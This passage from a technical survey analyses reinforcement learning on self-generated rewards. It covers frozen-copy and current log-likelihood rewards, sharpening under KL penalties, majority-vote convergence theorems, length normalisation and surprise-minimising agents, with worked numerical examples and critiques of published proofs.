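The coefficient is 2 in the three-answer example and about 4.8 million for an answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.95. An answer with probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ samples to appear, so a large coefficient means that finding the answer takes many samples.

They prove that this cost is unavoidable in general. Consider any algorithm that learns about the base model only by sampling answers and evaluating their likelihoods. For some class $\Pi$ of possible models with coverage coefficients up to about $C$, the algorithm needs at least on the order of

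$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\varepsilon))}$$

samples to put more than half the probability on the most likely answer for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

Sampling many answers to each prompt, keeping the most likely one, and fine-tuning on the results nearly achieves this bound. The guarantee requires that the class of models can represent the distribution of the kept answers. Huang and colleagues describe this method as minimax optimal, meaning that, for a constant $\delta$ and up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm of this kind needs fewer samples in the worst case. The result concerns the number of samples needed to find likely answers and is not evidence that the trained model's answers are optimal.

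The reinforcement learning version, which maximises $\log\pi_0$ with the KL penalty, needs more assumptions. On every prompt, the most likely answer must be at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as any other, for some margin $\gamma>0$. The model class must contain the optimum $\pi^*$, and no model in the class may differ too much from the base model. The penalty weight $\beta$ must be at most on the order of $\gamma\delta\varepsilon$.

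The margin matters because two answers with nearly equal probabilities earn nearly the same reward. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimum gives the first a probability of 0.99 once $\beta$ falls to about 0.12. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the same result requires a $\beta$ of about 0.004. Fine-tuning on the most likely sample avoids this problem because it picks the more likely of two nearly tied answers as soon as both appear among the samples.

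Reinforcement learning has an advantage over fine-tuning on the best sample if it explores deliberately instead of waiting for good samples. For a simple class of models whose probabilities are a softmax of $d$ known features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially in $d$ and doesn't depend on coverage. Fine-tuning on the best sample can need exponentially many samples in the same setting.

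Huang and colleagues argue that coverage may be good in practice, because earlier studies found that repeated sampling often produces a desirable answer. But the coverage coefficient concerns the single most likely text, and a model can produce many correct solutions without producing that one. They also prove versions of their results that accept answers close to the most likely one, and these versions require much weaker coverage.

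None of these theorems mentions correctness. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is a useful one.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to justify that assumption in *Generalist Reward Models* using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text.

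Given the text so far, $s$, a language model assigns each possible next token $a$ a score $f(s,a)$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the logits to make the training text as likely as possible. Li and colleagues show that one form of inverse reinforcement learning maximises the same expression, with action values in place of logits. The trained model's logits therefore already solve that inverse reinforcement learning problem.

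To get a reward from action values, subtract the value of the next state. Define the value of a state as $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$, and take the weight on entropy in their formulas to be 1. Since $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=f(s,a)-V(s)$, the reward for a token is

$$\hat r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi_0(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

When the "endogenous reward" is summed over the tokens of an answer, the values of neighbouring tokens cancel, leaving $\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+V(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so for a given prompt the reward ranks answers exactly as the frozen copy's log-likelihood does.

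Their main theorem compares the base model with the trained policy, which has the highest expected endogenous reward with no KL penalty, under an unknown true reward $r^*$. For answers of $H$ tokens, the base model falls short of the expert by at most a constant times $H^2\varepsilon_\pi$, and the trained policy by at most a constant times $H\varepsilon_\pi$. Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities, over every token in every context.

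The linear bound follows from the theorem's assumption that the expert's log-likelihood equals the true reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The model's log-likelihood is related to the endogenous reward in the same way. Apart from the prompt terms, the true and endogenous rewards for an answer differ by at most $H\varepsilon_\pi$, so the best policy under one reward earns within $2H\varepsilon_\pi$ of the maximum under the other.

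The assumption about the expert is very strong, because it requires people to write each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$. If correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer must be exactly $e\approx2.7$ times as common as each wrong one. Any two correct answers must also be equally common, however long or oddly worded they are. In the three-answer example, the most common answer is wrong, so the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply.

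The error term must also be small for the bound to be useful. If a token has probability 0.01 under the expert and 0.001 under the model in some context, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is at least 2.3. Rewards per token lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than $H$, and a bound of $2.3H$ or more is uninformative.

A smaller upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove that the trained policy is better than the base model. For example, three one-token answers could have true rewards of 0.69, 0.69 and 0. The expert gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as the theorem requires. If the model has learned probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, its expected true reward is 0.46. Reinforcement learning on its log-likelihood then produces a policy that always gives the third answer and earns a true reward of 0.

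Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a fixed copy of itself as the reward model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, and the score on MATH500 rose from 63.0 to 67.4. They compare the trained model only with the base model, so it is unclear whether other training would have raised the scores as much. In the one example they print, the base model drifts into nonsense and Python code while the trained model gives a short, clear solution, so some of the gain may come from cleaner output.

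They also argue that repeating the process with the trained model as the new copy would change nothing, because that model is already optimal for its own reward. This is true without a KL penalty, where the optimal model puts all its probability on the most likely answer. With a KL penalty towards each new copy, the distribution keeps sharpening. At $\beta=1$, each round squares and renormalises the probabilities, so the probability of the correct answer in the three-answer example falls from 0.3 to 0.237, then 0.112, then 0.017.

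### How well likelihoods rank answers

Both theories take the likelihood ranking as given, so its quality has to be measured. Li and colleagues tested the log-likelihoods of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The average accuracy was 70.2%, about the same as the 70.1% of the best of the trained reward models in their comparison. But accuracy was much higher on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) than on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%), which were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

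*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. An implicit one uses $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same loss and the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

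In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, the preferred ones, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

This happens because making one answer more likely takes probability away from other tokens that could have appeared in the same places, including those a paraphrase would use. An explicit model's score depends on its internal representation of the answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, whereas an explicit one can rank them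 correctly.

They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly. A change of wording means paraphrases or translations for the chat-trained models and a different mathematics benchmark for the mathematics-trained ones.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
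| General chat | changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models are not worse everywhere. After training on chat, they did ten points better on mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, so having to learn both does not explain the gap. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but did not generate a single correct cycle. The reference model does not explain the gap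 either, since the gap remained when they removed it and used a plain log-likelihood.

The 2% figure comes from models that had all been trained on preferences, so it doesn't predict how a plain frozen copy without that training would rank paraphrases. But the copy's reward also depends on the exact tokens, so it can score two answers with the same meaning very differently.

### When likely answers tend to be right

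Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that a model can answer wrongly most of the time even when its most likely answer is correct. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, sharpening at $\beta=1$ raises accuracy from 30% to 56%, and sharpening at $\beta=1/3$ raises it to 92%.

Huang and colleagues found signs of this in real models. They sampled up to 50 answers per question and kept the most likely one. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every pair of model and task, though it didn't always beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Accuracy sometimes fell with more samples, either because the model was weak or because the most likely answers were too short to include the reasoning. They also found that correct answers had higher likelihoods than incorrect ones overall, but that comparison pools all the questions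 in a task, so easy questions with likely and correct answers could produce the difference. The sampling test is more informative because it compares answers to the same question.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gets results on par with reinforcement learning, without any training, by sampling approximately from a power of the base model's distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that such samplers don't reach their target distribution and instead work by searching for likely answers. To test the target distribution directly, they trained models on the objective above, with a frozen copy's log-likelihood as the reward, a KL penalty towards the same copy and a target exponent of 4. The table shows accuracy in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

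| Model | Test | Untrained | Untrained, low temperature | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | collapsed |

The base model collapsed into very short answers, which the objective rewards because every extra token lowers an answer's total likelihood. Talwar and colleagues attribute the instruct models' stability to what those models had already learned about suitable answer lengths. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mild sharpening (exponent 1.5) also raised the chance that at least one of many samples was correct, while stronger sharpening lowered it.

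Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report larger gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards the same kind of target, also with exponent 4 and without reference answers, by weighting the model's own samples with a frozen copy's probabilities. MATH500 accuracy rose from 50.25% to 73.25%. Lowering the untrained model's temperature raises its accuracy to 70.13%, and the trained model scores 78.50% at that temperature. Training therefore adds about 8 points over lowering the temperature alone. Their method also adjusts the weights so that ending an answer early gives it no advantage, which removes one cause of the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw.

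The gain from a lower temperature takes little compute to measure before training. It was 19.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did best when trained on whole-answer likelihoods alone. The gain was 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same training lowered its MATH500 score by 4.75 points. When the training included a term that kept the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the frozen copy at low temperature, the score rose by 3.25 points instead.

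## Rewarding a model for its own current log-likelihood

If developers compute the log-likelihood with the model's current parameters instead of a frozen copy's, the expected reward is the policy's negative entropy, $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Entropy is never negative, so the maximum expected reward is 0, and every deterministic policy reaches it. The three-answer model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starts at $-1.03$. It would earn 0 by always giving the first answer, always giving the second, which is correct, or always giving the third. A frozen copy's log-likelihood would rank these three policies, scoring them $-0.69$, $-1.20$ and $-1.61$ respectively. Because the current log-likelihood scores them equally, proving that training reached the optimum would show only that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

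Rewarding low token entropy has the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the expected reward is minus the policy's average token entropy, so every deterministic policy maximizes it. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* warns that its own reward, the likelihood of an answer's meaning, lets a model become confident in a wrong answer. Its method leaves out questions on which the model's entropy is very high or very low.

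### The starting point decides

Since all deterministic policies score equally, the outcome depends on where training starts. The usual update follows the exact gradient of the negative entropy. With one softmax parameter per answer, the derivative with respect to answer $y$'s parameter is $\pi(y)\,[\log\pi(y)+H(\pi)]$, which is 0.168 for the first answer, $-0.052$ for the second and $-0.116$ for the third. Both $\pi(y)$ and the bracketed term are largest for the most likely answer, so its lead over every other answer grows with each small step, and its probability tends to 1.

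In the example, accuracy falls from 30% to 0%. If the correct answer had been the one with probability 0.5, the same training would have raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. If training affected each prompt independently in this way, accuracy after training would equal the share of prompts whose most likely answer is correct.

This assumes exact gradients. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for three outputs, training with exact gradients keeps the first two equal and ends at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the entropy is still 0.69 nats. In a real run, sampling noise would push the model towards one of those two outputs.

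### Refreshing the copy after every round

If developers train to the optimum for a frozen copy and then use the result as the new copy and KL reference, each round raises the current policy to the power $1+1/\beta$. After $k$ rounds the exponent on the original model is $(1+1/\beta)^k$. At $\beta=1$ it doubles every round:

| Round | Exponent on $\pi_0$ | First answer | Second answer (correct) | Negative entropy |
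|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.983 | 0.017 | −0.09 |

The reward is fixed within each round, but over many rounds the policy still becomes deterministic, as it does when the reward always uses the current parameters.

A heavier penalty only delays this. At $\beta=10$ the exponent grows by 10% a round and passes 8 after 22 rounds. The reference moves along with the policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy can move in one round but not in total.

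Natural policy gradient can produce the same sequence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that, for a softmax with one parameter per action, each step of this method adds the step size $\eta$ times the advantage to each parameter. When the reward is the current log-likelihood, this raises every probability to the power $1+\eta$ before rescaling, so one step with $\eta=1$ matches one full round in the table.

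### Holding the KL reference at the original model

If the reference stays at the original model $\pi_0$, the penalty can stop the sharpening, provided that it is heavy enough. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=(1-\beta)\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_0(y).$$

The penalty adds entropy to the objective with weight $\beta$, and the reward subtracts it with weight 1, so together they favor higher entropy only when $\beta$ is above 1.

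When $\beta$ is above 1, we can complete the KL divergence, as Korbak and colleagues do for a fixed reward:

$$J(\pi)=(\beta-1)\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\big],\qquad q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta-1)}.$$

Neither $Z$ nor $q$ depends on $\pi$, so $q$ is the only optimum. The exponent equals $1+\frac{1}{\beta-1}$, the same as for a frozen copy with a penalty weight of $\beta-1$. Switching from a frozen copy to the current model therefore has the same effect on the optimum as reducing the penalty weight by 1.

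At $\beta=1$ the entropy terms cancel and leave $\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_0(y)$, which is the same objective as rewarding the original model's log-likelihood with no penalty. This objective is linear in the policy, so the optimal policy always gives the original model's most likely answer.

When $\beta$ is below 1, the objective is strictly convex, so all its maxima are at deterministic policies. A policy that always gives answer $y$ scores $\beta\log\pi_0(y)$, which at $\beta=0.5$ is $-0.347$, $-0.602$ and $-0.805$ for the three answers.

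Each of these is a strict local maximum. If a policy always gives the third answer, moving 1% of the probability to the first lowers the score from $-0.805$ to $-0.828$, even though always giving the first answer would score much higher. The added randomness lowers the score by more than the shift towards a likelier answer raises it, because $\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$ is much larger in magnitude than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

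| $\beta$ | Shape of the objective | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | concave | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 |
| 1.5 | concave | 0.781, 0.169, 0.050 |
| 1.1 | concave | 0.996, 0.004, 0.00004 |
| 1 | linear | always the first answer |
| 0.5 | convex | always the first answer, with local maxima at the other two |

Training that starts at $\pi_0$ still ends at the first answer when $\beta=0.5$, but training that starts elsewhere may not. Suppose earlier fine-tuning has moved the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, while the reference is still the original model. With small natural-gradient steps, the policy converges to the answer with the largest starting value of $\pi(y)\,\pi_0(y)^{\beta/(1-\beta)}$. At $\beta=0.5$ this is the product of the answer's starting and reference probabilities, which is 0.10, 0.06 and 0.12 for the three answers. The policy therefore converges to the third answer,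 where the objective is $-0.805$, although the first answer would give $-0.347$.

The formula for $q$ is still defined when $\beta$ is below 1, but it is misleading. At $\beta=0.5$ the exponent is $-1$, which gives probabilities of 0.194, 0.323 and 0.484 and makes the original model's least likely answer the most likely. This policy is performatively stable, because it is optimal when the rewards are held fixed at the values it produces, but its score of $-1.17$ is the lowest of any policy.

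Another version keeps the reference at $\pi_0$ but computes the reward with a copy of the policy refreshed after every round. If the copy is proportional to $\pi_0^a$, the next policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{1+a/\beta}$. Starting from $a=1$, the exponents at $\beta=2$ are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. At $\beta=1$ they are 2, 3, 4 and so on, and at $\beta=0.5$ they are 3, 7 and 15. The threshold between convergence and unbounded growth is again $\beta=1$.

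The threshold also depends on how the code normalizes for length. If every answer has $T$ tokens and the code divides only the reward by $T$, the threshold is $1/T$. If it divides the penalty by $T$ too, the threshold returns to 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained with a penalty weight of 0.005, which for 300-token answers would be just above a threshold of $1/300$ but far below a threshold of 1.

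### The convergence theorem for majority votes

He and colleagues prove a similar result for majority-vote rewards. Let $p$ be the current policy's total probability of giving the majority answer, over all the ways of writing it out. If training held the votes fixed and ran to the optimum, with the current policy as the KL reference, this probability would become

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

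At $\beta=1$, a majority answer with probability 0.5 would rise to 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. A single gradient update moves only part of the way from $p$ to $p^*$.

The theorem makes two assumptions. Majority stability means that the vote chooses the same answer in every round. Effective learning means that $p$ is strictly higher after each update than before it. He and colleagues conclude that $p$ converges geometrically to 1, with the error $1-p$ shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, and that the policy converges to

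$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y':\,\text{ans}(y')=m}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\quad\text{if }\text{ans}(y)=m,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise},$$

where $m$ is the majority answer in the first round. The limit keeps the original mix of ways to reach $m$. A log-likelihood reward would instead concentrate on a single text. In the earlier example with six correct solutions at 0.1 each and one wrong text at 0.4, majority voting converges to the correct result and log-likelihood training to the wrong text.

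#### Strict increase is not enough

The two assumptions as stated do not imply that $p$ reaches 1. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, with each gain half the last. It rises at every step and the majority never changes, but $p$ never passes 0.6. A learning rate that decays too fast could produce this.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. It writes each update as a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$ and requires every $\eta_k$ to be at least some $\eta_{\min}>0$. In the counterexample these fractions shrink towards zero. With the stronger assumption, the error satisfies

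$$1-p_{k+1}=(1-p_k)\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right),\qquad\alpha=e^{1/\beta}.$$

Since $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, the second factor is at most $1-\eta_{\min}\frac{(\alpha-1)p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)p_0}$, which is below 1, so the error goes to zero at least geometrically. The published proof uses $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ instead of the fraction containing $p_0$. That is correct only in the limit as $p$ approaches 1, but $p$ still converges to 1 after the correction.

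It does affect the speed. Each round multiplies the error by $e^{-1/\beta}$ only late in training, and only if every update reaches the optimum. At $\beta=1$ this factor is 0.37, but the first full round from $p=0.5$ multiplies the error by 0.54. If each update covers 1% of the distance to the optimum, the factor is at best 0.994, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 360 rounds instead of three.

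He and colleagues tested the assumptions by training on four problems from MATH500, one at a time, with 1,024 votes per round. On each problem, the most common answer started with between 7% and 15% of the votes. The same answer stayed in the lead throughout training, and after 50 steps its share was between 98.5% and 99.8%. On one problem, the error fell nearly geometrically, from 20% at step 20 to 1% at step 50, or by roughly a factor of three every ten steps.

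#### Fewer votes

He et al. usually use eight votes, and a stable majority is much less plausible with that number. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the majority among the sampled answers from the answer that the policy is most likely to give. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and there are seven votes, the less likely answer wins the majority 29% of the time, and training then rewards that answer.

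In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove convergence without assuming majority stability. They replace the outcome of each vote with its expected value, so an answer's reward is its chance of winning, with ties split equally. In the three-answer example, these chances are 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16 when three votes are cast. One full round at $\beta=1$ changes the answers' probabilities to 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16.

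The most likely answer always has the best chance of winning the vote. The proof pairs each outcome in which a less likely answer beats it with the outcome in which their vote counts are swapped. The swapped outcome is more probable, so the most likely answer wins more often and its lead grows every round. The gains cannot shrink to nothing as they did in the counterexample, because the difference in expected reward has a positive minimum as long as the lead stays bounded. The theorem requires at least two votes, a single most likely answer at the start and full optimisation in every round. It leaves out sampling noise, so it doesn't rule out an unlucky series of votes changing which answer is most likely.

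*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studies averaged GRPO updates without a KL penalty, for an odd number of votes $K\ge3$. It groups all wrong answers together and lets $p$ be the probability of the correct answer. Then $p$ tends to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below. Grouping the wrong answers makes this threshold stricter than in a real vote, where a correct answer with probability 0.3 beats seven wrong ones with probability 0.1 each.

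Their formula also gives slower than geometric convergence. GRPO compares answers within a batch, so a unanimous batch produces no update, and near the end of training most batches are unanimous. When the error $1-p$ is small, it therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so it falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. He and colleagues' runs converged faster than that, so the formula, which gives each prompt its own parameter, does not reliably predict the speed of real training.

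All these theorems treat one prompt at a time, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prompts. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) measured the gradients of individual responses in five models. Over a batch of prompts, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within measurement error. Wilson attributes this to the errors having no common pattern and so cancelling out. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction, but flipping the same fraction by a shared rule destroyed it. This explains how an update can help even when many votes are wrong. However, it concerns only the direction of single updates, so long training could still end at each prompt's favourite answer.

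### Short answers and length normalisation

Chen, Chen and colleagues note that a sequence's log-likelihood falls roughly in proportion to its length. If each token has probability 0.95, a 100-token answer is about 28,500 times as likely as a 300-token answer.

The preference for short answers comes from the model's starting probabilities. It doesn't exist at the maximum, where a model that always gives the same 300-token answer also earns 0. Suppose a model gives one particular answer of a few words with probability 0.01, and otherwise writes one of about 4.8 million equally likely answers of 300 tokens. One round of sharpening at $\beta=1$ squares these probabilities, and the short answer's share goes from 1% to 99.8%. This happens because each long answer was extremely unlikely on its own, even though together they had 99% of the probability.

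Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards padding. If a model adds 100 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.999, to a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95, the summed log-likelihood falls slightly, from $-5.13$ to $-5.23$, but the average rises from $-0.051$ to $-0.026$. In training, He and colleagues saw very short answers under a sequence-probability reward and repetition under rewards averaged over tokens.

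Length normalisation can also change which answer the model learns to give. In the earlier example, the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and lengths of one and two tokens, so their normalised rewards start at $-0.51$ and $-0.46$. The usual update therefore makes the first answer less likely, and each update widens the difference between the rewards. Training ends with the model always giving the second answer. It would end with the first only if that answer's starting probability were above 0.618, where the two rewards are equal.

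This is a counterexample to a proposition by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues that, to first order, the normalised reward lowers entropy under natural policy gradient. Here the entropy rises from 0.67 to a peak of 0.69, when the answers are equally likely, and then falls. Their proof assumes that more likely answers get higher normalised rewards, which is true if all answers have the same length. When sketching how to extend their convergence theorem to other rewards, including this one, He and colleagues make the same assumption.

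Chen, Chen and colleagues correct for length differently. They raise the original model's distribution to a power, then multiply each answer's weight by $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They learn one $\lambda$ for each prompt during training, and a negative $\lambda$ increases an answer's weight with every token. The correction preserves the order of answers of the same length. Among distributions with the same average length, the corrected one has the smallest KL divergence from the power distribution. In a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correction reversed the order of about 9% of answer pairs.

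## Rewards from a model trained alongside the policy

SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, trains its density model alongside the policy, starting afresh in every episode. Berseth and colleagues repeat three steps until the episode ends:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state $s_t$.
2. The learner earns the reward $\log p_{\psi_{t-1}}(s_t)$, where $\psi_{t-1}$ stands for the density model's parameters before $s_t$ joins its data.
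3. The learner adds $s_t$ to the data and refits the density model.

The surprise of a state is minus this reward.

### Three steps in two states

The earlier density model for two states, A and B, has one pseudo-count for each: after $n$ visits, $n_A$ of them to A, it gives A a probability of $(n_A+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the learner can move freely between the states and there is no discounting. Three visits to A in a row earn

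$$\log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac23+\log\tfrac34=\log\tfrac14=-1.386.$$

The path A, B, A earns $\log\frac12+\log\frac13+\log\frac24=\log\frac1{12}=-2.485$. In general the total is $\log\frac{n_A!\,n_B!}{(n+1)!}$, so the order of the visits doesn't matter. The total is highest when all visits are to the same state, and it is equally high for A and B.

A learner that tosses a coin at the start of each episode and then stays in the chosen state also earns $-1.386$. This violates a bound that *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain the reward, which states that the expected total surprise is at least the sum of the entropies of the states at each step. Before the coin toss, each of the three states is equally likely to be A or B, so the entropies add up to $3\log2=2.08$, but the total surprise is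 1.39. The bound would hold if the density model were independent of the state it scores, but here both depend on the coin. The expected total surprise is still at least the entropy of the whole path, which is $\log2=0.69$. SMiRL therefore rewards regularity within an episode, but its episodes can differ from one another.

In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) describes two ways to earn more reward that can conflict, visiting familiar states and visiting states that will make later ones familiar. Suppose the learner has visited A twice and has ten steps left. Trying for A now works only half the time and otherwise leads to B, while going to B always works. Trying for A has the higher expected reward on the next step, $-0.84$ against $-1.39$. But always choosing B has the higher total over all ten steps, $-5.66$ against an average of $-7.73$ for always trying for A, because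 B soon becomes the familiar state.

### What the augmented state needs

The augmented state contains both the density model's parameters and the number of steps so far, because that number determines how far one more visit moves the estimate. In the two-state example, A's estimated probability is 0.75 after two visits, both to A, and also after six visits, five of them to A. One more visit to A raises it to 0.80 in the first case and to 0.78 in the second.

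When the state includes both the environment state and the density model, the current density model and the next environment state determine the next density model. The expected reward for an action is the average of $\log p_\psi(s')$ over the possible next states $s'$. The transition and reward rules are the same in every episode and don't involve the policy's parameters, so the problem is Markovian and stationary. If the rewards are bounded, the standard theorems apply.

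Log-likelihood rewards can be unbounded. The pseudo-counts keep every probability above zero, but a Gaussian density has no upper limit. At its mean, the log-density is 1.4 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.0 when it is 0.001. A learner that keeps its observations constant can therefore keep increasing its reward unless the code sets a minimum standard deviation.

The larger problem can also have too many states for a table of values to be practical. With ten states in the original problem, there are about 4.3 trillion possible sets of visit counts after 100 steps. Developers therefore use neural networks, and the theorems no longer guarantee that training finds the optimal policy.

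In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023) apply the same fix to novelty rewards, including bonuses based on visit counts and on the entropy of visited states. Their method requires a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that contains everything the reward depends on, encoded in a form that a network can use. They report better performance on several exploration problems. The right summary depends on the density model. If the model used only the last 20 observations, the state would have to include all 20 rather than just their average, because the next average depends on which observation drops out.

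### Tetris, Doom and a humanoid

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with three baselines. ICM rewards a learner for reaching states that a learned model of the environment predicts badly, RND also rewards novelty, and what they call the oracle trains on the task's own reward. They used 6 random seeds for Tetris and Doom and 12 for a simulated humanoid.

In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the game ends when they pile up to the top. The learner received no points for clearing rows. Berseth reports that after 2,000 epochs of training, it no longer lost and played about as well as the oracle. This is partly because, as an episode goes on, the density model gives high probability to blocks only near the bottom of the board, so a tall pile earns a low reward. ICM built increasingly varied patterns instead of clearing rows, and its game scores fell.

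In the Doom test, an agent trained with SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs that enemies throw. A humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, which made falls much rarer, and to jump forward on a treadmill to stay on it longer. With ICM, the humanoid jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill. Still, adding ICM's reward to SMiRL's worked better on the treadmill than SMiRL alone. The two rewards are compatible because ICM measures novelty with a model of how states change, while SMiRL measures surprise with a model of which states occur.

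Survival depended on the episode rules as well as the reward. When states are discrete, every log-probability is zero or negative, so ending an episode early can raise the total reward. In the two-state example, the total is $-0.69$ after one step and $-1.39$ after three. To remove this incentive, Berseth and colleagues used "God mode", in which the player cannot die, and soft resets, which restart the game without ending the episode.

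Hugessen and colleagues later trained a surprise-minimising agent on Tetris with five seeds. It consistently survived for more than 200 steps, and the surprise-minimising reward was a better learning signal than the game's own reward.

### The dark room

If nothing in an environment changes by itself, a learner can minimise surprise by doing nothing. Critics of the free energy principle, the neuroscience theory that organisms act to reduce surprise, call this the dark room problem. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that someone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room forever.

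Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-minimising agent that showed this problem in practice. It learned to stand still in a static maze and scored zero on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road.

Berseth and colleagues accept that static environments may have trivial solutions, but argue that realistic environments contain disturbances, so an agent must act to keep things predictable. Tetris fits this argument, because a player who ignores the falling pieces soon faces a full board. Hugessen and colleagues found the same in a game with randomly moving butterflies. The agent that had stood still in the maze learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes the picture.

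This reply doesn't help much when a language model is rewarded for the likelihood it assigns to its own text. Only the model's own choices make that text unpredictable, so the model can make it predictable by always writing the same answer, which is equivalent to staying in the dark room.

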